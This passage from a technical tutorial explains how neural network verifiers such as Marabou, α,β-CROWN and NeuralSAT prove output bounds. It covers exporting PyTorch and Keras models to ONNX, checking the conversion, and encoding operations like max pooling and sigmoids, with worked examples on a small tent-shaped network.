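Marabou differs most from a general solver in having a component that reasons about whole layers. This component works out the layers from the constraints, so the user doesn't need to supply them, and it recalculates the limits on every neuron's value after each split. If the new limits show that a ReLU is always active or always inactive, the search no longer needs to split on it. Kokke and Komendantskaya, who built StarChild, also co-authored the Marabou 2.0 paper.

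### Bounds instead of cases

Marabou calculates these limits by bound propagation, which other verifiers use as their main method. Bound propagation uses the limits on the input to calculate guaranteed lower and upper limits for every neuron, then compares the limits on the output with the requirement, without searching for a solution.

The simplest version uses intervals. A positive weight carries an upper limit to an upper limit, and a negative weight turns a lower limit into an upper one. For the tent-shaped network, this gives

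b₁ = x lies between −1 and 1, so f₁ lies between 0 and 1
b₂ = x − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so f₂ lies between 0 and 0.5
y = f₁ − 2f₂ lies between 0 − 2 × 0.5 = −1 and 1 − 2 × 0 = 1

The upper limit of 1 combines f₁ = 1 with f₂ = 0, which no single x can produce.

In deep networks, these errors build up from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured this effect incidentally when they used intervals for some of the neurons in handwritten-digit classifiers to save memory. In the shallowest classifier they tested, this made almost no difference to the output limits. In the next, the limits moved by up to about 6, and in the deepest by almost 800, which is too much for the limits to prove anything about the classifier's decision.

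Linear relaxation avoids much of this by keeping x in the formula until the end. Suppose a ReLU's input b lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The ReLU's graph then lies between two straight lines:

αb ≤ ReLU(b) ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line goes through the origin and can have any slope α from 0 to 1. If a ReLU can't switch between active and inactive, it equals b or 0, so no approximation is necessary.

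For an upper limit on y, we need the upper line for f₁, which has a positive weight, and the lower line for f₂, which has a negative one:

f₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2
f₂ ≥ α(x − 0.5)
y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2α)x + 0.5 + α

With α = 0, the right-hand side is 0.5x + 0.5, which reaches 1 at x = 1, so the limit is no better than the one from intervals. With α = 0.25, the x terms cancel and leave y ≤ 0.75, which is the best limit this method can give. A larger α makes the limit worse because the right-hand side reaches 3α at x = −1.

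CROWN does this for whole networks. It starts from the output, replaces each ReLU in the last hidden layer with one of its two lines, substitutes the previous layer's formula, and continues until only the network's inputs remain. *Fast and Complete*, a 2020 paper, added a procedure now known as α-CROWN, which uses gradients to adjust the slopes and tighten the bounds, much as training adjusts weights. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the procedure can stop at any time and the result will still be sound.

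### Branch and bound

An upper bound of 0.75 proves that y is at most 0.8, but not that it is at most 0.6. The error comes from the upper line for f₁, which is at 0.75 when x = 0.5, while the ReLU itself is at 0.5. No choice of α changes that line, so we have to split on the first ReLU.

If it is inactive, x lies between −1 and 0. Then f₁ is 0, and x − 0.5 is always negative, so f₂ is 0 as well and y = 0.

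If it is active, x lies between 0 and 1 and f₁ equals x exactly. Only f₂ still needs a line:

y ≤ x − 2α(x − 0.5) = (1 − 2α)x + α

With α = 0.5, the x terms cancel again, and y ≤ 0.5. The larger of the two limits is 0.5, which is the true maximum. One split is enough to prove that y is at most 0.6, without splitting the second ReLU.

Branch and bound repeats this as many times as necessary. It keeps a list of subproblems, calculates bounds for each, removes those whose bounds prove the requirement, and splits the rest. When the list is empty, the requirement holds for every input. The best-known verifier of this kind is alpha-beta-CROWN, usually written α,β-CROWN. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), written by its developers, describes how the tool first tries to find a counterexample with projected gradient descent, then tries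 to prove the requirement with bounds alone, and uses branch and bound only if both fail.

A verifier can split the range of an input instead of a ReLU, halving either the widest range or the one that affects the bound most. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five. Images have far too many inputs for this, so splitting ReLUs is usually better for them.

In the example, the first ReLU's input was x itself, so each case of the split was just a shorter range of x. Deeper in a network, "this ReLU is active" is a condition on a combination of many inputs, which plain CROWN cannot take into account. Earlier verifiers passed each subproblem to a linear programming solver, which can handle such conditions but is slow. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds the condition into the bound itself.

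Splitting the second ReLU instead of the first shows how. In the active case, x − 0.5 is at least 0 and f₂ equals x − 0.5, so

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2(x − 0.5) = 1.5 − 1.5x

If we ignore the condition and let x go down to −1, this only shows that y is at most 3. But because x − 0.5 can't be negative in this case, we can add any positive multiple of it to the right-hand side, and the inequality still holds:

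y ≤ 1.5 − 1.5x + β(x − 0.5)

With β = 1.5, the x terms cancel and the limit falls from 3 to 0.75. To reach 0.5, the tool would also have to update the limits on the first ReLU, which is always active when x is at least 0.5. As with α, every permitted value of β gives a valid limit, so the tool can adjust β by gradient steps and stop at any point. Wang and colleagues prove that with the best possible α and β, the result matches that of a linear programming solver that starts from the same neuron limits.

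The β terms also make the method complete for ReLU networks. Some combinations of splits are impossible, such as the first ReLU being inactive and the second active in the tent-shaped network. CROWN by itself can't always detect this, so it could be left with subproblems that no input satisfies but that it can't rule out. With β, the limit for such a subproblem can be lowered indefinitely, which shows that it is empty.

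### Why this suits GPUs and PyTorch

Calculating bounds for one subproblem takes a fixed sequence of matrix multiplications, and other subproblems need the same sequence with different numbers. A verifier can therefore process thousands of subproblems together, as a framework does with a batch of images during training. Simplex is much harder to batch because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

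Wang and colleagues' tests on small image classifiers show how much this matters. They compared their method with BaBSR, an earlier branch-and-bound verifier that uses linear programming. These are the averages over 100 robustness properties of one network, with a limit of one hour each:

| | BaBSR | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2,368 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Subproblems | 1,021 | 208,018 |
| Timeouts | 36% | 3% |

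β-CROWN went through about 1,760 subproblems a second, while BaBSR took more than two seconds for each one. It used far more subproblems and still finished sooner. The BaBSR figures come from earlier work, so some of the difference may be due to hardware.

α,β-CROWN runs on PyTorch. Its bounding library, auto_LiRPA, treats the network as a graph of PyTorch operations and has a rule for bounding each one. Working backwards through the graph takes about as long as calculating gradients. The bounds, slopes and β values are ordinary PyTorch tensors, so PyTorch can supply the gradients for adjusting them and run everything on a GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report that the library can process up to hundreds of thousands of subproblems in one pass. The main constraint is then memory, and in their branch-and-bound experiments, the α values for individual neurons took up more of it than the network's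 weights did.

### NeuralSAT: bounds inside an SMT solver

SMT solvers record every conflict as a clause, whereas branch and bound keeps no record of why a subproblem failed. Reluplex largely gave up this advantage. According to *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023), it moved the choice of whether each ReLU is active or inactive out of the SAT part and into the theory solver, where clause learning doesn't apply. The paper's own verifier, NeuralSAT, moves that choice back into the SAT part.

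NeuralSAT gives each ReLU a Boolean variable that is true when the ReLU is active. The SAT part assigns values to these variables. After each assignment, the theory solver uses linear programming to check whether the choices so far are compatible, then calculates bounds with the same library as α,β-CROWN. If the bounds rule out a violation, NeuralSAT abandons the current choices. If they show that another ReLU must be active or must be inactive, NeuralSAT sets its variable immediately.

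To prove that y is at most 0.6 in the tent-shaped network, NeuralSAT would look for an input where y > 0.6. The run could go like this:

1. With no choices made, the bound is y ≤ 0.75, so a violation is still possible.
2. NeuralSAT guesses that the first ReLU is inactive. The bound becomes y ≤ 0, which rules out a violation. It learns the clause "the first ReLU is active" and takes back the guess.
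3. The clause forces the first ReLU to be active. The bound becomes y ≤ 0.5, which again rules out a violation. There are no guesses left to take back, so the answer is unsat.

Branch and bound would have done the same work here. Learned clauses only help when a dead end depends on a few of the choices that led to it. Suppose the solver has made 40 choices and finds that two of them are enough to cause the conflict. It can then exclude that pair for the rest of the search and jump back past several choices at once. In the largest network that Duong and colleagues tested, with 62,464 neurons, the learned clauses involved 16 ReLUs on average. A clause of that length excludes one in 65,536 of the possible on/off patterns, so a search needs many such clauses, or shorter ones, to rule out a large share of the patterns.

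NeuralSAT also restarts if it seems stuck. It drops all its guesses, keeps the clauses it has learned and tries the ReLUs in a different order. On 60 deliberately hard problems, it solved 58 with restarts and 38 without. Both versions learned clauses, so this measures the benefit of restarting with learned clauses, not the benefit of learning them. α,β-CROWN, which had no clause learning, solved all 60. Duong and colleagues point out that α,β-CROWN had been optimised for years and that its developers had tuned it for each set of problems, whereas NeuralSAT was an untuned prototype.

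The two approaches have since moved closer together. α,β-CROWN now includes BICCOS, which derives extra constraints from the splits it has already explored and uses them to tighten later bounds. In 2024, Marabou's developers were still working towards full clause learning.

### What the specialised tools give up

Z3 accepts formulas about real numbers, integers, bits, strings and arrays, in any combination of "and", "or" and "not". A network can therefore be one part of a larger problem, and parts of the network can be unknown, as the biases were in the Johns Hopkins experiment. Specialised verifiers are faster partly because they accept a narrower range of problems.

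Reluplex handles only linear constraints and ReLUs over real numbers. Marabou 2.0 is closer to Z3, since users can add their own linear constraints and more than ten kinds of non-linear ones, which lets them check systems that don't fit the usual network formats. Researchers wrote out their own constraints for Decima, a graph neural network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster, to check whether the cluster's users could get their jobs done sooner by misstating the resources they need. Marabou proved that they couldn't in most of the cases examined, but found that they could in some. Marabou can't split curved functions such as the sigmoid into linear cases, so it has to refine an approximation step by step.

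NeuralSAT has the structure of an SMT solver but only one theory, which covers the network and its property. The 2023 version accepted only ReLU networks. Ladner and colleagues report that by 2026 it could enter every benchmark in the competition's main track, including those with sigmoid networks and vision transformers.

α,β-CROWN is in one respect more general than a solver for linear arithmetic, because it can bound functions such as sines, exponentials and products of variables. But the inputs must form a box, with a separate range for each. If a requirement applies only inside a circle, the user has to draw a box around the circle and check that every point in the box either lies outside the circle or meets the requirement. Li and colleagues show how to rewrite several standard safety and stability conditions from control engineering in this way.

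Curved functions also can't be split into a finite set of linear cases. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds, but a small error usually remains. If the true value is very close to the limit, the tool may keep splitting until it runs out of time. This happens in stability proofs, where the quantity that must decrease reaches zero at the point of balance, so Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance there.

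## How does a model get from TensorFlow or PyTorch into a verifier?

A Z3 script needs only the weights from Keras, because the programmer writes the rest of the network by hand. Specialised verifiers build their own representation of the network, so they also need its operations and the connections between them. A developer can give the verifier a file in the framework's own format, export the network to a shared format called ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), or use a verifier that runs inside the framework.

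### Reading a framework's own files

Marabou could read TensorFlow files from its first release in 2019. Its *Tensorflow Example* script passes `fc1.pb` to `Marabou.read_tf`. The file holds a frozen graph, in which constants have replaced the trainable variables. Marabou turns the graph's operations into equations and ReLU constraints. The script then sets limits on the inputs and outputs and calls the solver.

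A reader like this connects one framework to one verifier. Connecting three frameworks to 13 verifiers this way would take 39 readers, whereas a shared format needs only three exporters and 13 readers. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) listed 13 verifiers that used seven network formats between them. The ACAS Xu networks existed in at least three of these formats. Another benchmark, DAVE, existed only in the format of the verifier Neurify, and no other verifier had used it.

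Seven of those 13 verifiers could read some ONNX files, and the field has since settled on that format. Wu and colleagues describe ONNX as the main format for Marabou 2.0 and expect to phase out the TensorFlow reader eventually. The current release still includes that reader, but a new project has little reason to depend on it.

### What an ONNX file holds

An ONNX file describes a network as a graph. Each node is an operation, and the connections show where each operation gets its inputs. The tent-shaped network y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) needs three nodes, `Gemm`, `Relu` and `Gemm`, where `Gemm` multiplies by a matrix and adds a bias. The file also contains the weights and the names and shapes of the inputs and outputs.

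Every file declares an opset version, which identifies the edition of ONNX's operator list that it uses. Operators with the same name can differ between editions. `Squeeze`, for example, removes dimensions of size one from an array. Up to opset 12, the node stored the list of dimensions as a fixed setting, but from opset 13 it receives the list as an input. A verifier therefore has to know the edition as well as the operator's name. (ONNX defines its operators in prose, without a formal semantics, so two programs can also disagree about the same edition.)

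Exporting a model to ONNX loses some information. According to the documentation for SOL, NEC's software for speeding up neural networks, ONNX files don't record which parameters are trainable or the sizes of dynamic dimensions (those the developer has left open). The file also doesn't contain the requirement to be checked, so the developer has to supply it separately.

Exporting a Keras model takes one line:

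```python
model.export("tent.onnx", format="onnx")
```

According to Keras' *Model export for inference*, exporting to ONNX with the `format` argument works whether Keras is running on TensorFlow, JAX or PyTorch. Without that argument, Keras writes a TensorFlow SavedModel. Older tutorials often use the keras2onnx converter, but ONNX has stopped developing it and directs users to tf2onnx, which also converts TensorFlow models built without Keras. The tf2onnx documentation warns that TensorFlow has many more operations than ONNX, so some models cause problems.

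For PyTorch, here is the tent-shaped network again, with its export:

```python
import torch
from torch import nn

net = nn.Sequential(nn.Linear(1, 2), nn.ReLU(), nn.Linear(2, 1))
with torch.no_grad():
    net[0].weight.copy_(torch.tensor([[1.0], [1.0]]))
    net[0].bias.copy_(torch.tensor([0.0, -0.5]))
    net[2].weight.copy_(torch.tensor([[1.0, -2.0]]))
    net[2].bias.zero_()
net.eval()

torch.onnx.export(net, (torch.zeros(1, 1),), "tent.onnx",
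                  external_data=False)
```

PyTorch stores these matrices with one row per neuron, the transpose of the Keras layout, and the exporter handles the difference. The array of zeros is an example that gives PyTorch the input shape.

PyTorch can save the weights in a separate file from the graph, and must do so for models above ONNX's 2 GB limit. For smaller models, setting `external_data=False` keeps both in one file, which prevents anyone from passing the graph to a verifier without the weights. If an export fails, the PyTorch documentation recommends rerunning it with `report=True` to get a report on the problem.

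### A session with Marabou

Marabou's Python package is called maraboupy. This script checks the same two limits as the Z3 example, 0.6 and 0.4:

```python
from maraboupy import Marabou

options = Marabou.createOptions(verbosity=0)

for limit in (0.6, 0.4):
    network = Marabou.read_onnx("tent.onnx")
    x = network.inputVars[0].item()
    y = network.outputVars[0].item()

    network.setLowerBound(x, -1.0)   # inputs the requirement covers
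    network.setUpperBound(x, 1.0)
    network.setLowerBound(y, limit)  # the requirement, negated

    exit_code, vals, stats = network.solve(verbose=False, options=options)
    print(limit, exit_code)
    if exit_code == "sat":
        print("x =", vals[x], "y =", vals[y])
```

`read_onnx` replaces all the code that copied the network into Z3. Marabou identifies each variable in the network by an integer, and `inputVars` and `outputVars` hold the integers for the inputs and outputs. Here, `x` and `y` are two of these integers. For an image classifier, `inputVars[0]` would be an array with the shape of the image.

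Marabou returns unsat for 0.6 and sat for 0.4, with an x somewhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The Z3 version searched for y > 0.4, but a lower bound in Marabou includes its end point, so this script searches for y ≥ 0.4. Marabou could therefore return x = 0.4, where y is exactly 0.4 and the requirement "y is at most 0.4" still holds. The unsat answer is still valid because it proves that y is always below 0.6, which is slightly stronger than the requirement. Running each counterexample through the original model, or setting the bound slightly above the limit, avoids false alarms.

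`vals` is a dictionary that maps variable numbers to values. It is empty when the answer is unsat, but it can also be empty after a timeout, so the script should check the exit code before reporting a proof. Marabou's online reference shows `solve` returning only `vals` and `stats`, as earlier versions did. Isac (2026), one of the tool's developers, describes that documentation as outdated in the tutorial *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*.

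Many requirements compare outputs with each other. Wu and colleagues give the example of checking whether a network's first output can be at most half its second. With Marabou's newer interface, the constraint looks almost like the mathematics:

```python
network.addConstraint(Var(Y[0]) <= 0.5 * Var(Y[1]))
```

The older interface takes a list of variables, a list of coefficients and a constant, as in `addInequality([Y[0], Y[1]], [1, -0.5], 0)`. The same function can check robustness by testing whether another class j can score at least as high as the correct class c. The developer adds `addInequality([Y[c], Y[j]], [1, -1], 0)`, which requires Y[c] − Y[j] to be at most 0. A classifier with ten classes needs nine such queries, and it is robust only if all nine are unsat. Marabou's `addDisjunctionConstraint` function can combine them into a single query.

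### The same network in auto_LiRPA

auto_LiRPA, the bounding library behind α,β-CROWN, takes the PyTorch model directly, so there's no file to export:

```python
from auto_LiRPA import BoundedModule, BoundedTensor, PerturbationLpNorm

centre = torch.zeros(1, 1)
bounded = BoundedModule(net, centre)
ptb = PerturbationLpNorm(norm=float("inf"), eps=1.0)
region = BoundedTensor(centre, ptb)

lower, upper = bounded.compute_bounds(x=(region,), method="alpha-CROWN")
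print(lower.item(), upper.item())
```

The code follows the pattern in auto_LiRPA's *Quick Start*. `BoundedModule` wraps the model, and `BoundedTensor` attaches a region to an input, here every point within 1 of zero. `compute_bounds` then returns guaranteed limits on the output. The script doesn't include a requirement, so the developer compares the limits with the requirement separately.

One call can't bring the upper limit for this network below 0.75, as the calculation with α showed earlier. It therefore can't prove the limit of 0.6, which Marabou proved, or produce a counterexample for 0.4. To prove 0.6, the developer can split the input range at zero by hand, with one call centred on −0.5 and another on 0.5, both with `eps=0.5`. For larger networks, α,β-CROWN splits automatically.

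For classifiers, auto_LiRPA's *API Usage* describes another argument, a matrix `C` that the library applies to the outputs before it calculates the bounds. If there are three classes and the first is correct, the rows of `C` are (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1), so the library bounds the margins by which the first class's score exceeds each of the others. If both lower bounds are above zero, the classifier is robust in that region. Bounding each margin directly usually gives a tighter result than bounding the scores separately and subtracting, because two scores can rise and fall together.

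### Other verifiers built on PyTorch and JAX

Several newer tools are also built on a framework. Ladner and colleagues report results for three of them in the 2026 competition, which had 13 entrants.

n2v came eighth. For a given set of inputs, it calculates either the exact set of outputs that the network can produce or a larger set that is guaranteed to contain them all. Its MATLAB predecessor, NNV, needs a commercial licence, but n2v needs none. It was also one of the few entrants to attempt every benchmark. It has a separate mode that estimates the set of outputs from samples and gives a probability instead of a proof, so a user has to check which mode produced a result.

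ACT, from the University of New South Wales, came tenth. It has built-in support for PyTorch, but it translates each model into its own intermediate representation before analysing it. To catch mistakes in verifiers, it also runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values lie within the bounds it has calculated, since a value outside them means the bounds are wrong.

Bright, from the University of Kent, is written in JAX, Google's numerical computing framework. It came seventh, although it is still under development and handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs.

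These rankings are weak evidence of how well the tools work inside a framework, because the competition gives every entrant its networks as ONNX files. A verifier written in JAX doesn't necessarily accept JAX models. Agate, another JAX-based entrant, for example, reads an ONNX file and combines the network and the requirement into a new model. Someone with a JAX model in Keras can still use any of the entrants by exporting the model to ONNX.

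### Checking the conversion

The basic safeguard is to run the original model and the exported file on many inputs and compare the outputs. ONNX Runtime, a program that runs ONNX files, makes this easy:

```python
import numpy as np
import onnxruntime as ort

session = ort.InferenceSession("tent.onnx")
name = session.get_inputs()[0].name
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
worst = 0.0

for _ in range(1000):
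    x = rng.uniform(-1, 1, size=(1, 1)).astype(np.float32)
    with torch.no_grad():
        expected = net(torch.from_numpy(x)).numpy()
    actual = session.run(None, {name: x})[0]
    worst = max(worst, float(np.abs(expected - actual).max()))

print(worst)
```

The largest difference should be tiny, since only rounding should separate the two. For a real model, the test should include actual examples as well as random inputs, especially examples near the boundary of the requirement.

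This covers the step from PyTorch to ONNX, but the verifier then has to interpret the file. Marabou's *ONNX Example* tests that interpretation by evaluating a network with both Marabou and ONNX Runtime and requiring the outputs to agree within 0.000001. It tests only one point, where every input is 1. Varied inputs make a better test, because an image with the same value everywhere looks identical if a program swaps its rows and columns. The equivalent test for auto_LiRPA, which builds its own graph from the PyTorch model, is to compare `bounded(x)` with `net(x)`.

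These comparisons are tests, so they can miss a difference that appears only on rare inputs. For instance, PyTorch's older exporter runs the model once on an example input and records the operations. If the model contains a Python `if` that depends on the input, the exported file contains only the branch that the example took. A comparison finds the fault only if some test inputs take the other branch.

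A comparison also can't find a step that is missing on both sides. The missing step is most likely to be input scaling, because applications often scale their data before it reaches the model. In Shriver and colleagues' Fashion MNIST example, the training code subtracts 0.2860 from each pixel and divides the result by 0.3530. Pixels between 0 and 1 therefore reach the network as numbers between about −0.81 and 2.02, and a brightness change of 0.1 becomes a change of about 0.28. If the developer forgets this and gives the verifier a distance of 0.1, the proof covers brightness changes of only about 0.035 instead of the intended 0.1. Shriver and colleagues' specification avoids this mistake by also dividing the distance by 0.3530.

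ACAS Xu networks have the same problem, because their requirements are in feet and radians while the networks take scaled inputs. When Marabou loads these networks in their original format, it can build the scaling into the first and last layers, but only if the user sets `normalize=True`. CAISAR, a platform that can call Marabou and other provers, has a revised ACAS Xu example whose specification includes the scaling explicitly. A simpler solution for a new model is to make scaling its first layer before exporting it. Subtracting and dividing by constants is linear, so this adds no case splits. Running the exported file on raw data and comparing the result with the output of the whole application tests whether the scaling is correct.

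Axis order causes trouble with images because TensorFlow normally stores them as batch, height, width, channel (NHWC), while ONNX's convolutions expect batch, channel, height, width (NCHW). onnx2tf's *Tools to convert ONNX files (NCHW) to TensorFlow format (NHWC)* (2026) exists largely because of this difference. An exporter can leave the input in TensorFlow's order and insert a step that reorders the data, so the developer has to check the input order of each file. The convolutional network in Marabou's example, for instance, takes its input with the channel last.

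The mistake is easiest to miss when a requirement lists the pixel values in one long row, which is common in VNN-LIB, the standard format for requirements. In a colour image, the second number in the row is the green value of the first pixel in one order and the red value of the second pixel in the other. A good test image has a single bright pixel away from the centre, with a different value in each channel. If the developer lists its values in the same order as the requirement, the exported network should give the same output as the original.

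During training, dropout switches off random neurons, and batch normalisation rescales values using the average and spread of the current batch. In normal use, dropout does nothing and batch normalisation uses stored constants. Keras's `export` method and PyTorch's exporter both produce the normal version by default, but Keras's lower-level `ExportArchive` can also save a training version. In PyTorch it's safest to call `net.eval()` before exporting, and auto_LiRPA also needs this call. If the same input gives different outputs when run twice, dropout is probably still on. If an input gives different outputs alone and in a batch with others, batch normalisation is probably in training mode.

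Shapes that depend on the input are another problem for verifiers, which usually need to know the size of every array in advance. Often only the batch size is unspecified, and the developer can set it to 1. For the tent-shaped network, a Keras developer can do this by passing `input_signature=[keras.InputSpec(shape=(1, 1), dtype="float32")]` to `export`. A PyTorch developer can leave out the `dynamic_shapes` argument. If a dimension is still unspecified, `session.get_inputs()[0].shape` shows a name or `None` instead of a number. It's harder to fix a network that uses an input's value to decide how much of an array to keep. Agate couldn't handle such operations in the 2026 competition, and a developer may have to rewrite that part of the model.

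An unsupported opset usually causes an error when the verifier loads the file. `onnx.load("tent.onnx").opset_import` shows which version the file uses. Both Keras and PyTorch accept an `opset_version` argument, and PyTorch's documentation recommends choosing a version that the receiving program supports. The ONNX project also has a tool for converting files between versions. After converting a file, the developer should compare it with the original model again. Sometimes the verifier supports the opset version but lacks an operation the model uses, and changing the opset won't help.

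Software updates can introduce any of these faults into a conversion that used to work. The competition organisers check counterexamples with fixed versions of ONNX, ONNX Runtime and Python, and a development team can do the same for its own comparisons.

### DNNV: one problem, many verifiers

Verifiers that read ONNX may still differ in the operations and kinds of requirement they accept. Shriver and colleagues built DNNV to handle these differences. The user supplies an ONNX file, a requirement written in a small language based on Python, and the name of a verifier. DNNV simplifies the network, adapts the requirement, writes both in the verifier's format and runs the verifier. If the verifier reports a counterexample, DNNV runs the network on it to confirm that it breaks the requirement.

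Simplification replaces operations that a verifier lacks with ones that it has. Batch normalisation is a good example. After training, it computes γ(z − μ)/s + β, where all four Greek and Latin letters other than z are constants. If the previous layer computes z = Wx + b, the two steps together are

(γ/s)Wx + γ(b − μ)/s + β

At inference, batch normalisation is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, so DNNV can combine it with an adjacent linear layer into a single layer. Neurify and the 2021 version of Marabou did not support batch normalisation, but they could check the simplified network.

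DNNV can also change the form of a requirement. Suppose a clothing classifier must never score "sneaker" above "pullover" when its answer is "coat". For verifiers that can check only robustness, DNNV appends layers to the network to classify each output as a violation or not. The requirement holds if the extended network never outputs "violation", which a robustness verifier can check.

Shriver and colleagues found that DNNV raised the share of existing benchmarks that verifiers could handle from 30% to 74%. The conversion code for all 13 verifiers took about 2,000 lines of Python. But every layer DNNV adds and every operation it replaces could introduce an error, so an unsat answer depends on DNNV being correct, as well as the exporter and the verifier.

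### Verification in MATLAB

Companies that already use MATLAB can buy much of this workflow. MathWorks' *Verify Robustness of Imported ONNX Network* shows how to import an ONNX file into MATLAB and check whether small input changes can alter the network's classification. This feature has been available since the first 2024 release. It also works for models trained in PyTorch or TensorFlow, though importing them into MATLAB adds another conversion.

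The first 2026 release added an interface to α,β-CROWN. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* runs that verifier on the original ONNX files, with requirements written in VNN-LIB. The preceding example in the series checks the ACAS Xu benchmark with MathWorks' own verifier, so a user can compare the two sets of results. If they agree, a mistake in either tool is less likely, but the ONNX file could still be faulty.

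NNV, the predecessor of n2v, is a free alternative for people who have MATLAB. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes its latest version, which reads ONNX files and supports video classifiers and graph neural networks. Automated tests run on every change to the code.

### Which tools are maintained in 2026

| Tool | What the developer supplies | Latest sign of activity |
|---|---|---|
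| tf2onnx | TensorFlow or Keras model | version 1.17.0, March 2026 |
| keras2onnx | Keras model | archived in October 2021 |
| Marabou | ONNX file | tutorial, July 2026 |
| α,β-CROWN with auto_LiRPA | ONNX file or PyTorch model | won the 2026 competition |
| n2v, ACT and Bright | ONNX file; n2v and ACT also work with PyTorch | entered the 2026 competition |
| DNNV | ONNX file | version 0.6.0, August 2022 |
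| MATLAB's tools | ONNX file or MATLAB network | first 2026 release |

The most important entry for TensorFlow users is tf2onnx, which ONNX (2026) lists as stable and ready for production. DNNV is the one to avoid for new work. Ecosyste.ms' *dnnv* entry shows that it needs Python 3.9 or older and an ONNX package version below 1.11, while the competition now uses 1.21. DNNV's lead developer, David Shriver, entered Agate in the 2026 competition while it was still an early version, and it finished last.

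Marabou is harder to judge. Researchers still teach and use it, but it didn't enter the 2026 competition, and its ready-made Python package supports only Python 3.8 to 3.11, on Linux and macOS. auto_LiRPA needs Python 3.11 or later, according to Ecosyste.ms' *auto_LiRPA* entry. Running both examples above in one environment therefore requires Python 3.11. Otherwise, one environment can train the model and export it as an ONNX file, and another can run Marabou on that file.

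## Which layers and operations can a solver represent?

A model can export to ONNX without errors and still contain an operation that the verifier can't handle. This depends mostly on the kind of arithmetic the operation needs:

| Arithmetic | Examples | Z3 | Specialised verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | dense layers, convolution, average pooling, batch normalisation after training | decides | represent exactly |
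| Piecewise linear | ReLU, leaky ReLU, max pooling, sign, argmax | decides, given enough time | bound, then split into cases |
| Products of variables | squares, attention scores | decides in principle, but often too slowly | bound with planes |
| Exponentials and similar functions | sigmoid, tanh, softmax, GELU | may answer "unknown", or can't state the function | bound with lines, then use smaller ranges |

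A network belongs to the same class as its hardest operation, so adding one sigmoid to a ReLU network moves it out of the second row.

### Linear layers

A convolution, like a dense layer, only multiplies inputs by constants and adds the results, but it reuses a small set of weights at every position in the image. Average pooling over a 2 × 2 window multiplies each of the four values by a quarter and adds them. Residual connections, which add an earlier layer's output to a later one's, are linear too.

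Batch normalisation is also linear after training. Layer normalisation, which most transformers use, divides by the standard deviation of the current input, and this requires a square root and division by a variable. Ladner and colleagues report that the α,β-CROWN team replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation in the transformers it supplied for the 2026 competition.

### Encoding max and argmax

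Max pooling returns the largest value in a window. In Z3, two statements define it:

```python
m = Real("m")
s.add([m >= v for v in window])      # no value exceeds m
s.add(Or([m == v for v in window]))  # m is one of the values
```

A verifier that supports only ReLUs can represent max pooling with the identity max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). Applying it three times gives the maximum of a 2 × 2 window. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small constant, such as 0.01, instead of replacing them with zero. With that constant, it equals 0.01z + 0.99 ReLU(z), so the same verifier can represent it too.

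Argmax returns the position of the largest value. For three scores, this expression gives 0, 1 or 2, and picks the first position if there is a tie, as NumPy does:

```python
k = If(And(y[0] >= y[1], y[0] >= y[2]), 0,
       If(y[1] >= y[2], 1, 2))
```

Z3 can decide queries that contain this expression, but argmax is awkward for bound propagation because its output jumps between integers. If the computed bounds don't determine which score is largest, the verifier may establish only that k lies between 0 and 2. For a requirement about the chosen class, it is better to remove a final argmax before exporting the model and compare the scores directly.

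The sign function, which outputs −1 or 1, has the same problem. The 2026 competition included traffic-sign classifiers that use it to save memory and energy. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 tasks, but no tool proved the property in any of the other nine. Some of those nine properties may also be false, so the result doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the sign function.

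### Enclosing a sigmoid between two lines

The sigmoid is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), but Z3's Python interface has no exponential function for real numbers. It accepts a fixed number raised to a variable power, so a script can closely approximate the sigmoid, but Z3 has no general method for such terms and may return "unknown". GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that is common in transformers, is harder to represent because its exact form uses the cumulative normal distribution, which Z3's Python interface can't express.

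Verifiers enclose the curve instead. For z between −2 and 2, the sigmoid σ(z) always satisfies

0.472 + 0.204z ≤ σ(z) ≤ 0.528 + 0.204z

These are two parallel lines, 0.056 apart. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, stores the same information as a slope, an offset and an error interval. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses it to analyse language models.

To see what the gap costs, take a network with two sigmoid neurons and the output

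y = σ(z) + σ(−z)

The output is always 1, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). Adding the two upper lines cancels the z terms and gives y ≤ 1.056. This bound is much tighter than the one from intervals, which is about 1.76, but it doesn't prove that y is at most 1.05.

Splitting the range at zero helps. For z between 0 and 2, we can use

σ(z) ≤ 0.542 + 0.19z
σ(−z) ≤ 0.5 − 0.19z

and the limit falls to 1.042. By symmetry, the other half gives the same limit, so one split proves that y is at most 1.05. A limit of 1.01 needs more splits, and no finite number of them can prove a limit of exactly 1.

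You can add such lines to a Z3 script by hand, with a new variable `v` in place of σ(z):

```python
s.add(z >= -2, z <= 2)
s.add(v >= 0.472 + 0.204*z, v <= 0.528 + 0.204*z)
```

The first line is only safe if the requirement or a separate proof keeps z in that range. An unsat answer then holds for the real sigmoid, because the constraints always allow its true value. StarChild instead replaced the curve with straight lines, so its proof applied to a different network. A sat answer may be a false alarm, because the constraints also allow values of v that aren't on the curve. The counterexample therefore has to be run through the original model.

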